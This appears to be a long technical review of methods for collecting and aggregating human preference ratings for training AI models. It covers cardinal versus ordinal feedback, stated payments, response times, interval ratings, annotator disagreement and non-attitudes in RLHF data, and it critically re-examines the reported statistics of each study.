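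$$\frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 2}$$

For scores of 60 and 80, $\alpha$ is 2.4 and $\beta$ is 1.6, so the peak is at 0.7. The peak is always the average of the scores, so the curve is mainly useful for deciding what annotators see next. In each round, EASL picks the items with the widest curves and fills the other four places on each screen mostly with items that have similar estimates. Annotators therefore spend less time on pairs with an obvious order.

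Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested EASL on the frequency of 150 verbs, using word counts as the right answer, and on how liberal or conservative 150 political statements were. For the verbs, two rounds of EASL gave about the same rank correlation with the word counts as three separate ratings per verb. For the statements, four EASL judgements per item were about as good as six separate ratings. In both cases, a team could annotate 50% more items for the same money. Ranking ten machine translation systems also took fewer judgements with EASL than with separate ratings.

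One version in the experiments used only the order of the five items on each screen. It ranked items efficiently too, but it compressed the scores into too narrow a range. The correct values below are averages from an earlier set of human ratings, on a scale from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal).

| What the statement claims | Order only | EASL | Separate ratings | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
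| Democrats are corrupt | 30 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Bush kept the country safe | 32 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Obama is right | 75 | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Republicans are useless | 76 | 92 | 92 | 100 |

Stretching the results of comparisons to fill the scale wouldn't solve the problem in general, because comparisons can't show where a whole set of items belongs on the scale.

EASL's estimates are just averages, so its advantage must come from showing items side by side, from how it chooses them, or from both. The experiments don't separate these two effects. Showing annotators five random items at a time would separate them, and if that worked nearly as well as EASL, a team could get most of the benefit without software to select items.

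EASL's curves also don't show whether annotators agree. Scores of 0 and 100 give $\alpha = \beta = 2$, and so do two scores of 50. The curve narrows as scores accumulate, however much they conflict, so a team that wants to know where annotators disagree has to keep the individual scores.

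## What order leaves out: the strength of a preference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that even a perfect ranking of the responses to every prompt may not show which of two models is better. They propose that developers ask annotators how much each improvement is worth to them.

### Two models that each win a prompt

The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives a better answer to a medical question, and model B writes a better birthday message.
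2. Which model is better overall depends on how much each of these wins matters.
3. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt, but weigh the prompts differently. One then prefers A overall and the other prefers B.
4. Both developers would give identical answers whenever they compared two responses to the same prompt.
5. An algorithm that uses only these comparisons must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

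More comparisons don't help, because the two developers would agree on those too. The proof applies to any method that uses only comparisons within prompts, including DPO and reward models. It shows that no such method can always find the best model, but not that these methods usually fail.

The problem matters because training seems to trade some prompts off against others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of that may be noise.

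Even for a single prompt, knowing the order of preference may not be enough if a model's responses vary. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of choosing between an action that is always mediocre and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Knowing that good is better than mediocre, and mediocre better than catastrophic, isn't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

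Whitfill and Slocum conclude that alignment needs cardinal feedback, which is slightly stronger than what they prove. Annotators could also compare two improvements and say which matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings can determine the scores up to a choice of zero and unit. Annotators could even compare whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum think one such judgement might take weeks.

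### How often people choose a response and how much they care

The distances between scores in the Bradley-Terry model don't necessarily reflect how strong a preference is, because the model infers them from how often people choose each response. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. If both preferences hold 99% of the time, both score gaps are 4.6, although the second improvement matters far more.

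A preference can also be strong without being common. Suppose 60 people each gain 1 unit of benefit from response A, while 40 people each gain 10 units from response B. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B does more good in total (400 units against 60). The comparisons would look the same if everyone gained 1 unit, but then A would be the better choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about populations of annotators in general.

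In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average user satisfaction could be lost in the worst case when training uses only pairwise choices. They assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a number $\beta$ sets how reliably the user chooses the response they like more. When $\beta$ is large, the best achievable average satisfaction can be about $\beta$ times what RLHF or DPO achieves, or far more if training must also keep the model close to a reference copy. No method using these choices can guarantee a factor below about $\beta/2$. The loss grows with $\beta$ because a user who always picks the better response never reveals how much better it is. The loss with real users may be much smaller than in the worst case.

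Most preference datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose one response over the other. Reward models can still learn something about strength, because they tend to give similar responses similar scores. In a simulation by Kaufmann and colleagues with error-free choices, the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with the true gaps. The tendency to score similar responses alike helps less across unrelated prompts, because no comparisons link them.

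### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in this work. The annotators judged over 25,000 pairs of responses. For most pairs, they chose the better response and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. These payments were hypothetical. For some pairs, they used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of money. The annotators reported that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time per pair.

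Money is appealing as a measure because 5 dollars is worth five times as much as 1 dollar, while a rating of 5 doesn't mean "five times as good" as a rating of 1. The amounts also look sensible in the paper's two examples. One annotator gave a value of 6.34 to a full answer about data structures when the alternative was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The value was 0.13 when both responses adequately explained the term "nuclear family".

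Two other checks on the data are less convincing. A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained by DPO. But DPO doesn't train a model to match payments, so a model that predicted almost no difference for any pair might also have beaten the DPO model. Whitfill and Slocum also treat the payments as evidence against Bradley-Terry because they don't follow a logistic curve. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise around the true gap for each pair, and makes no assumption about how gaps vary from pair to pair.

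### Does knowing the strength produce better models?

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, annotators chose a response and named a payment. They then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers used DPO and cardinal DPO, a version that fits the payments, to choose a mixture of the two models. Because only the mixture can be adjusted, DPO always favours the model that wins more prompts, and cardinal DPO always favours the one with the larger total payment. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up someone's payments predicts their overall choice better than counting wins.

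Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that only cardinal DPO was right in 32 of these and only DPO in 4. In the other 12, the annotator had no overall preference, so both methods counted as right.

This is good evidence that the payments contain information about the strength of a preference, but the size of the advantage is less certain. The same annotators supplied the payments and the overall choices, so they may have tried to make the two consistent. The researchers also piloted several versions of the task and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Counting wins was already right in five cases out of six. Over many prompts, strength should change which model comes out ahead mainly when one model's wins matter systematically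 more than the other's.

The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences. A reward model scored both responses in each pair. Cardinal DPO was trained on the exact difference between the scores, and DPO only on which score was higher. Cardinal DPO achieved 50% more reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a team could collect only a tenth as much of it. That is too optimistic, because real annotators can't report exact differences. On a small set of shared pairs, the five annotators agreed only about 67% of the time.

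The third experiment used the real payments. All rows of the table except the last show how often each trained model favoured the response the annotator preferred.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
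| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum's interpretation is that cardinal DPO trains the model mainly on the differences that matter, while DPO trains it too much on style. The results fit that interpretation, but both models did little better than guessing on the held-out pairs, and the paper gives no error bars. The two figures for style are exactly what 6 and 5 out of 9 would give, so that sample may have been tiny. The results also depend heavily on the constant that keeps the model close to its reference copy. With one setting, cardinal DPO scored 65% on all pairs and DPO scored 50%, but with another, both scored 34%.

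On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, cardinal DPO beat GPT-4 about 55% more often than DPO did. But both models lost at least 94% of the time. With 500 prompts, the difference would be only about ten wins, which could easily be chance. A small model would struggle against GPT-4 anyway, so the low scores don't show that cardinal feedback fails, but they do make this a poor test of it.

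### Can hypothetical payments measure strength?

People tend to overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, compared stated and real payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, but a few extreme cases raised the mean to 2.60. Whitfill and Slocum cite this work as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different.

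Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate large amounts by a larger factor than small ones. This matters because only the relative sizes of the payments affect which model is best, so overstating everything by the same factor would be harmless. Their model predicts that a stated $10 is worth about $10 in real money, while a stated $32.50 is worth only about $16. An improvement that seems more than three times as valuable as another may therefore be worth only 1.6 times as much. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies, but it was also larger for more valuable products. Most single chatbot responses are probably worth little enough to avoid the largest overstatements, but the important exceptions, such as medical errors, are the cases the method is supposed to identify.

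The same payment is also a larger sacrifice for a student than for a well-paid engineer. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which gives everyone the same spread. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem is about one person's preferences, and using a different constant for each annotator changes how much weight each gets. The scaling also hides real differences, because an annotator who happened to judge mostly serious errors would have their payments scaled down to match those of someone who judged mostly matters of style.

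The payments also measure what an answer is worth to the annotator. Someone who doesn't have an illness might pay very little to correct a dangerous answer about it.

### "Much better" and "slightly better"

An easier way to record the strength of a preference is to let annotators grade their comparisons. Many annotators already do this, but Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the usual binary labels discard ties and grades such as "slightly better".

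One reason for discarding slight preferences is that they are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, preferences originally graded as slight were less likely to keep the same direction when the comparison was repeated.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

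With so few comparisons, the difference between the grades could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the grades measure strength. Moving one step on the five-point scale can turn a slight preference into a tie, which counts as a change, but would only turn a strong preference into a slight one. So the instability is not a sign that people choose these grades carelessly.

To test its models, that study kept only the "much better" answers, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons that had a preferred response. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the contrast between strong and slight preferences. The published results don't show how often participants repeated the same grade, so they give little evidence of how reliably people report the strength of a preference.

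Grades are also only ordinal. "Much better" is stronger than "slightly better", but the grades don't measure how much stronger, and annotators may set the boundary between them differently.

### Response times

Developers could also measure strength without asking for it, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists often explain this with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The more strongly a person prefers one response, the faster the evidence drifts towards its boundary.

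*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the drift equals the score gap and the boundaries are at ½ and −½. The chance of each choice is then the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the times add information:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second})}{2 \times \text{average time}}$$

With a gap of 5, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 10, 99.995%. It would take hundreds of choices to tell the two gaps apart, but the average decision time is half as long for the larger one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times significantly improved results on image-preference benchmarks.

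However, response times don't solve the problem of the spelling mistake. People notice a misspelled word at once but may need several minutes to realise that medical advice is dangerous. Judged by response times, the spelling mistake would then seem to matter more.

They also vary with the annotator's speed and the length of the text. ResponseRank tries to avoid this by using only the order of times among similar comparisons:

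1. It groups comparisons by annotator and text length.
2. Within each group, it sorts them from fastest to slowest.
3. It trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster comparisons. An artificial last entry with a gap of zero pushes the other gaps above zero, so the reward model also learns which response won.

Training treats each sorted list as a series of draws. The chance that a comparison is drawn next is $e^{\text{gap}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\text{gap}}$ over all remaining entries. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

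In simulations, ResponseRank performed as well as Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons with four annotators per pair. In some runs, they replaced response times with other signals. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts.

| What determined the order | RewardBench 2 score |
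|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Chance | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated grade, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times were no better than a random order, and both made the reward model worse. This may be because the recorded times included the extra work of grading and explaining each choice, so a simpler task might give more useful times. Among one annotator's comparisons, time typically correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with how strongly the four annotators agreed.

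Stated grades improved the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement helped most, and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement required four annotators for every pair, so the total number of judgements was 2.8 times as large. Agreement also measures how many annotators share a preference, and they can all agree about something as minor as a spelling mistake. The result shows that information about which preferences are widely shared makes a reward model more accurate, but not that the model has learned which preferences matter most.

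### What ranges on a shared scale add

If annotators place responses to different prompts on one scale, the distances between their ranges measure the strength of each preference. Suppose one annotator marks these ranges for the two models from the start of this section:

| Prompt | Worse response | Better response | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | [10, 20] | [70, 80] | 50 to 70 |
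| Birthday message | [60, 70] | [75, 85] | 5 to 25 |

The smallest possible gap between two responses is the distance from the top of the lower range to the bottom of the higher one, and the largest is the distance from the bottom of the lower range to the top of the higher one. Pairwise comparisons would record one win for each model, while the ranges show that the medical improvement is at least twice as large as the other, even if the annotator is unsure exactly where each response belongs.

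That conclusion holds only if the scale is cardinal, meaning that a step from 10 to 20 matters as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that the same distance means the same thing for every prompt. Annotators who give each prompt's worst response about 10 and its best about 90 would make the difference between worst and best look equally important for every prompt. Anchors from both trivial and serious prompts might discourage this, but annotators would then have to compare responses to unrelated prompts, which is difficult. With Goldilocks, the distances also depend on how far apart somebody placed the first anchors.

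A team could check the scale by asking annotators to choose between improving one response from 20 to 60 and improving two responses from 40 to 60. Both options add 40 points in total, so if the scale is cardinal, annotators should value them about equally.

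## Representing ambiguity and disagreement as a distribution

Ranges from several annotators are easy to average, but the average can hide disagreement. In case P, two annotators marked [1, 3] and two marked [7, 9], while in case Q all four marked [1, 9]. Averaging the bounds gives [1, 9] for Q, which matches what every annotator marked, but it gives [4, 6] for P, a range in which no annotator would accept any position.

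### Coverage curves

Wagner, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *From Interval-Valued Data to General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets*, avoid this problem by keeping a whole curve. In their interval agreement approach, the height of the curve at each position $x$ is the share of annotators whose range includes it:

$$c(x) = \frac{\text{number of ranges that include } x}{\text{number of annotators}}$$

For case P, this coverage curve has two blocks of height ½, one from 1 to 3 and the other from 7 to 9. For case Q, it has a block of height 1 from 1 to 9.

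The area under the curve equals the average width of the ranges, which is 2 in P and 8 in Q, so it measures ambiguity. The curve's height shows agreement, reaching 1 only where every annotator would accept the position. Ellerby, Miles and colleagues (2020) used such curves in *Insights from interval-valued ratings of consumer products* to see which product qualities left consumers unsure. Product ethics stood out, and the researchers suggest that regulators could use such findings to improve labels.

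A curve doesn't record who marked which range. Suppose one annotator marks [1, 5] and another marks [3, 7]. They are equally unsure but place the item differently. If they marked [1, 7] and [3, 5] instead, they would agree about the centre, but one would be much surer than the other. Both pairs produce the same curve, so a team should keep the individual ranges too.

The curve also isn't a probability distribution, because its area isn't 1. Dividing by the area fixes this, but an annotator who marks a range 8 units wide still has four times as much influence as one who marks 2 units. Since some people habitually mark wide ranges, it is usually better to give every annotator the same total weight and spread it evenly over their range.

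### Scoring ambiguity and disagreement separately

Judgment Sieve, Chen and Zhang's procedure for choosing between more context and a discussion, needs one score for ambiguity and another for disagreement. With positions running from 0 to 1, $N$ annotators, and a range $[l_i, u_i]$ for annotator $i$, the scores are

$$M_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i}\left[\frac{\text{overlap}_{ij}}{u_i - l_i} - (u_j - l_j)\right]$$

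Ambiguity, $M_a$, is the average width of the annotators' ranges. The fraction in the formula for disagreement, $M_d$, is the share of annotator $i$'s range that annotator $j$ also accepts. Wide ranges overlap a lot even by chance, so the formula subtracts the overlap that Chen and Zhang expect from a randomly placed range, which is the width of $j$'s range. It then negates the result, so higher scores mean more disagreement, and a score below zero means people agree more than chance would predict.

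The table shows the scores for P, Q and a third item that all four annotators place at [4, 6].

| | All mark [4, 6] | Case P | Case Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Disagreement | −2.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The ambiguity scores are sensible, but the disagreement scores are not. P counts as better-than-chance agreement even though the two camps' ranges don't overlap, because each annotator gains 0.8 for the one person who marked the same range and loses only 0.2 for each of the two people in the other camp. The annotators agree completely on Q, yet its score is much closer to P's than to that of the item at [4, 6]. Agreement between two identical ranges can exceed chance by only 1 minus their width, so people who mark wide ranges can never score high on agreement.

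The chance level is also an approximation. On a scale with ends, a randomly placed range as wide as those in Q would cover about 94% of [1, 9], not 80%. With exact chance levels, the disagreement scores would be −0.34 for P and −0.19 for Q, which makes Q look more disputed. Dividing each pair's agreement by its maximum possible value, as kappa statistics do, would solve this for ranges of equal width, giving both Q and the item at [4, 6] a perfect score.

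A simpler solution is to split the variance into a part within annotators' ranges and a part between their midpoints. If each annotator's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, the total variance is the average variance within the ranges (width² ÷ 12 for each range) plus the variance of the midpoints. On the original scale from 0 to 10, P has a variance of 0.33 within ranges and 9 between midpoints, while Q has 5.33 within ranges and 0 between midpoints. The point ratings of 2, 2, 8 and 8 have a variance of 9 in both cases.

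### Matching the remedy to the problem

Judgment Sieve adds context to items with high ambiguity scores and sends those with high disagreement scores to discussion. If both scores are high, context comes first, because earlier research found that discussion can fail when an item is ambiguous. This order also reduces the harm from the flawed disagreement score, since an item like Q would get context before anyone looked at its disagreement.

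In the experiment, separate groups of workers marked ranges with no remedy, with context, or with new guidelines. Five people judged each item in each condition. Another 40 workers produced the guidelines by discussing their differences in groups of two or three. One of their rules was that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic.

The reductions described earlier, on the most ambiguous and most disputed tenths of items, could be partly due to picking items with extreme scores. But that should have made both remedies appear to work on both groups. In each group, only the matching remedy produced a significant reduction, which is better evidence that the remedies work than the size of the reductions alone. This doesn't establish that the matching remedy beat the other one, because each matching remedy differed significantly only from no remedy.

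The guidelines also significantly increased ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs, while reducing disagreement. Chen and Zhang suspect that they made annotators notice relationships between words that they hadn't considered. Some annotators may have been sure of their first answers only because they had overlooked other interpretations.

Applying the guidelines to every item had no significant effect on either score. Many guidelines were too narrow to help with other items or allowed new arguments, such as whether two words form a "natural progression".

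Chen and Zhang then simulated the full procedure by replacing the original ranges only for the most ambiguous tenth and the most disputed tenth of items. Average disagreement about word pairs fell by 8.7% and average ambiguity of comments by 6.4%, but neither overall reduction was significant. Even these figures may overstate the improvement, because only items with extreme scores received new ranges. Collecting new ranges for the same items without any remedy would have shown how much of the improvement the remedies caused.

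### Estimating a shared range

Some questions call for one answer from a group. For example, a company may want its experts' shared view of how likely a security breach is, and some experts may be more reliable than others. Kloft and colleagues designed the interval consensus model for such cases. It estimates one consensus range per item and gives more weight to people whose answers fit the group's pattern across many items.

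The model first converts each range into a location and a width that have no upper or lower limit. With positions from 0 to 1, a range $[L, U]$ becomes

$$\text{location} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\,\ln\frac{L}{1-U} \qquad\qquad \text{width} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\ln\frac{U-L}{\sqrt{L(1-U)}}$$

If any range has zero width or touches an end of the scale, the researchers first add a small constant to each part so that the logarithms are defined.

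The paper's example compares [0.80, 0.90] with [0.40, 0.50]. Both are 0.1 wide, but their converted widths are −0.85 and about −1.2. The range near the end of the scale counts as wider because people have less room to mark a wide range there. The converted locations are 1.47 and −0.16.

The model then assumes that annotator $i$'s converted location for item $j$ follows a bell curve:

$$\text{location}_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}\left(a_i T_j + b_i,\; \text{standard deviation } \frac{a_i}{E_i \lambda_j}\right)$$

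Here $T_j$ is the consensus, $E_i$ is the annotator's expertise and $\lambda_j$ is how easily people can recognise the consensus for this item. $a_i$ corrects for an annotator's habit of using the ends of the scale too much or too little, and $b_i$ corrects for a habit of leaning towards one end. Widths follow a similar formula without $a_i$. Because the spread is inversely proportional to expertise, an annotator with twice the expertise has about four times the weight.

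Kloft and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with 10 to 200 people and 5 to 40 items. In all 16 combinations, its consensus ranges were closer to the true ones than simple means or medians were. Increasing the number of people from 10 to 50 roughly halved the error. Even with 10 people and 5 items, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.92 for both locations and widths.

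The data were simulated from the model being tested, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have with real data. Expertise was harder to estimate than the consensus. With 10 people, the correlation between true and estimated expertise for locations was 0.71 for 20 items and 0.80 for 40.

The researchers also applied the model to real ranges from 209 people, who marked the probabilities that each of 16 words and phrases could describe. For "never" and "always", the model's consensus was close to 0% and 100%, while the medians fell closer to the middle. The model also rated people as low in expertise if they did not centre their range for "fifty-fifty chance" on 50%, which could help a team find careless annotators.

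### What happens to two camps

The model assumes that everyone shares one consensus, which is reasonable for "fifty-fifty chance" but not for case P. If we average P's converted locations and widths with equal weights and convert back to the original scale, we get a range of [3.6, 6.4], which lies entirely in the gap between the camps.

Weighting by expertise could make the problem worse, because the model estimates expertise from how well someone's answers fit everyone else's. If 70 annotators think that profanity alone doesn't make a comment toxic and 30 think it does, the 30 may look less expert however carefully they work. The model could also treat their higher ratings as a personal leaning, $b_i$, and remove it from the consensus. It would then produce a precise estimate of the majority's view, with no sign that a minority disagreed.

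Kloft and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and mention a consensus model for point ratings that can identify several groups, each with its own consensus. Until a similar model exists for ranges, a team should check the coverage curve for separate blocks before estimating a consensus.

### Does a crowd estimate better with ranges?

Allowing ranges might make annotators less accurate, because they no longer have to settle on a best guess. But it might also help a team identify the most accurate guesses, if annotators who mark narrow ranges know more.

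*Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Ellerby and Wagner, 2022) tested both possibilities with a jar of sweets. Eighty people estimated the jar's weight and the number of sweets in each of four colours. Half gave single estimates and half drew ranges. The table shows the average error of each group's combined estimate across the five questions, with weight rescaled to the 0 to 120 scale used for the sweets.

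| Combined estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Mean of single estimates | 18.4 |
| Median of single estimates | 19.3 |
| Mean of the ranges' midpoints | 15.5 |
| Median of the ranges' midpoints | 17.0 |
| Centre of mass of the coverage curve | 16.0 |
| Peak of the coverage curve | 22.1 |

The mean of the midpoints did best, but two of the five questions account for nearly 90% of its advantage over the mean of single estimates. Different people used each format, so a few lucky guesses could explain the gap. Individual errors didn't differ significantly, at 22.8 with ranges and 23.5 without. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but would probably have missed a small one. So drawing ranges didn't reduce accuracy much, though it may not have improved it.

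The peak of the coverage curve did worst because people tended to underestimate the larger numbers. A few high guesses pulled the averages towards the truth, but the peak depends only on where the most ranges overlap.

Narrow ranges were no more accurate than wide ones in this study, so giving them more weight wouldn't have helped. Ellerby and Wagner suggest that people may not have tried very hard, or that nobody could be sure because some of the sweets were hidden. They therefore ran a small second study in which 22 people estimated the number of penguins in four photographs. The person with the most ranges containing the right answer won 100 Australian dollars, and ties went to whoever gave the narrowest ranges.

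This time, narrower ranges were more accurate (p = 0.005). The relationship was weaker for larger estimates, and the published coefficients imply that it disappeared at around 150 penguins. The study changed both the task and the incentive, so it can't show which one mattered. If the incentive did, teams collecting ranges about toxicity or helpfulness have a problem, because they can't reward correct ranges when there is no correct answer.

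### Predicting which items people will dispute

A team could save money if it knew in advance which items needed more annotators. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict the spread of ratings from the text alone. They used three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic comments, with point ratings on three- or five-level scales.

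Some of their models predicted the variance directly, while others predicted the share of annotators who would choose each level and calculated the variance from that. Both approaches worked about equally well. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 for toxicity, just under 0.4 for offensiveness and up to 0.45 for hate speech. These correlations are high enough to help a team decide which items to send to more annotators, but too low for the predictions to replace those annotators' ratings.

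The small number of ratings per item may be part of the difficulty. The hate speech dataset had about 11 annotators per item, while the other two had 4 or 5. With so few ratings, the variance depends heavily on who gave them, so even a perfect model couldn't predict it well.

To find items that divide people into camps, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an Opposition Index. It uses the shares of annotators who choose the low, middle and high parts of the scale:

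$$\text{index} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The index is 1 if half the annotators choose one end of the scale and half choose the other, and 0 if at least one end is not chosen by anyone. The models could distinguish items with no opposition from those with some, but they predicted only about 0.4 for items with an index near 1. Such items were rare in the offensiveness and hate speech data, and a split may depend more on who the annotators are than on the text.

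The index is 1 for both P and Q when calculated from the point ratings. Spreading each annotator's weight evenly over their range, with the scale divided into thirds, keeps P at 1 but lowers Q to 0.34. Q stays above 0 because pooling the ranges makes one person's doubt look partly like opposition between people. A model trained to predict such distributions could learn to distinguish the two cases better than one trained on point ratings, but a team would still need the individual ranges to separate them completely.

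### Do all answers express a preference?

Ratings can also vary because some annotators have no view and give a number only because the task requires one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call such answers non-attitudes in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often almost unrelated.

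The PRISM dataset contains 44 cases in which one annotator gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them as follows:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| No preference | 25 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 |
| A mistake, such as not reading the response | 4 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 |

One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a stable preference that would produce those ratings, and the researchers classified cases as non-attitudes largely on that basis. Their counts therefore depend on their own judgement of the content, and they may have missed some explanations, such as an annotator rating the greeting by comparison with whatever came before it.

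In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, wording also affected the ratings. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

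In PluriHarms, removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had no real preferences, the original verdicts on those prompts depended on noise.

The details make this conclusion much less certain. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these prompts were probably so borderline that almost any change in the pool could change the verdict, and removing a random half of the annotators would have shown how many.

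The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 90 would seem more consistent than someone who rates a question about protecting your own data low and a request for help with stalking high, although the second person may have thought harder about both prompts.

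This could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But strict annotators may object to whole topics, while lenient ones judge each request on its details. If so, filtering out the less consistent annotators would make the data look cleaner by removing a point of view.

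### Different values or different readings

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect a variety of values, worry about this kind of loss. They treat much disagreement as a real difference between people that a dataset should preserve. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such differences exist but argue that a team should first check whether the answers express preferences.

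An example from Zhang and Çöltekin shows how hard it can be to tell from ratings why raters disagree. Five people judged a comment that criticised men for using insulting words about their girlfriends. Three rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, perhaps because it quoted the insults. The two may have stricter values, or they may have understood the task as finding offensive words. Some of the five may also have had no firm opinion and might answer differently if asked again.

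Repeating the question in different ways could separate these explanations:

| What the team does | No preference | Different values | Different reading of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again weeks later | Answers change | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Rewords the item but keeps its meaning | Answers change | Answers stay the same | Answers usually stay the same |
| Asks about related items | Little pattern | Each person follows their values | Each person follows their reading |
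| Defines the criterion more exactly | Answers still change | People still disagree | People move closer together |

If answers are stable over time but change with the wording, people are probably constructing their preferences as they answer. Reversing the order of two responses in a comparison is another check, because someone with a real preference should choose the same response in either order.

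Stable answers alone don't prove that people have different values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can apply that meaning consistently for years. A clearer definition would reveal the misunderstanding, but it has to clarify the question without prescribing the answer. The rule in Chen and Zhang's experiment that statements about policies aren't toxic does prescribe the answer, so annotators who follow it will agree more even if some still find a particular statement toxic.

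### How much repetition is enough

The most informative comparison is between how much people differ from themselves and how much they differ from each other. Suppose each annotator in P and Q rates the item twice, picking a random point in their range each time. Two random points in a range are on average a third of its width apart, so a person's two ratings would differ by about 0.7 in P and 2.7 in Q. Ratings from two different people in Q would also differ by about 2.7. In P, ratings from people in opposite camps would differ by 6, about nine times the difference between one person's two ratings.

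Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first answer. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. For important datasets, they suggest having the same people judge 20–30% of the items again after one or two weeks.

They also advise having 15 to 20 repeats per annotator before judging how reliable that person is. If 5–8% of items are repeats, each person has to rate about 190 to 400 items, while workers in experiments like Chen and Zhang's rated only ten. A team with many short-term annotators can still pool their repeats to estimate how much of the spread comes from people changing their own answers, but it can't reliably decide whom to exclude.

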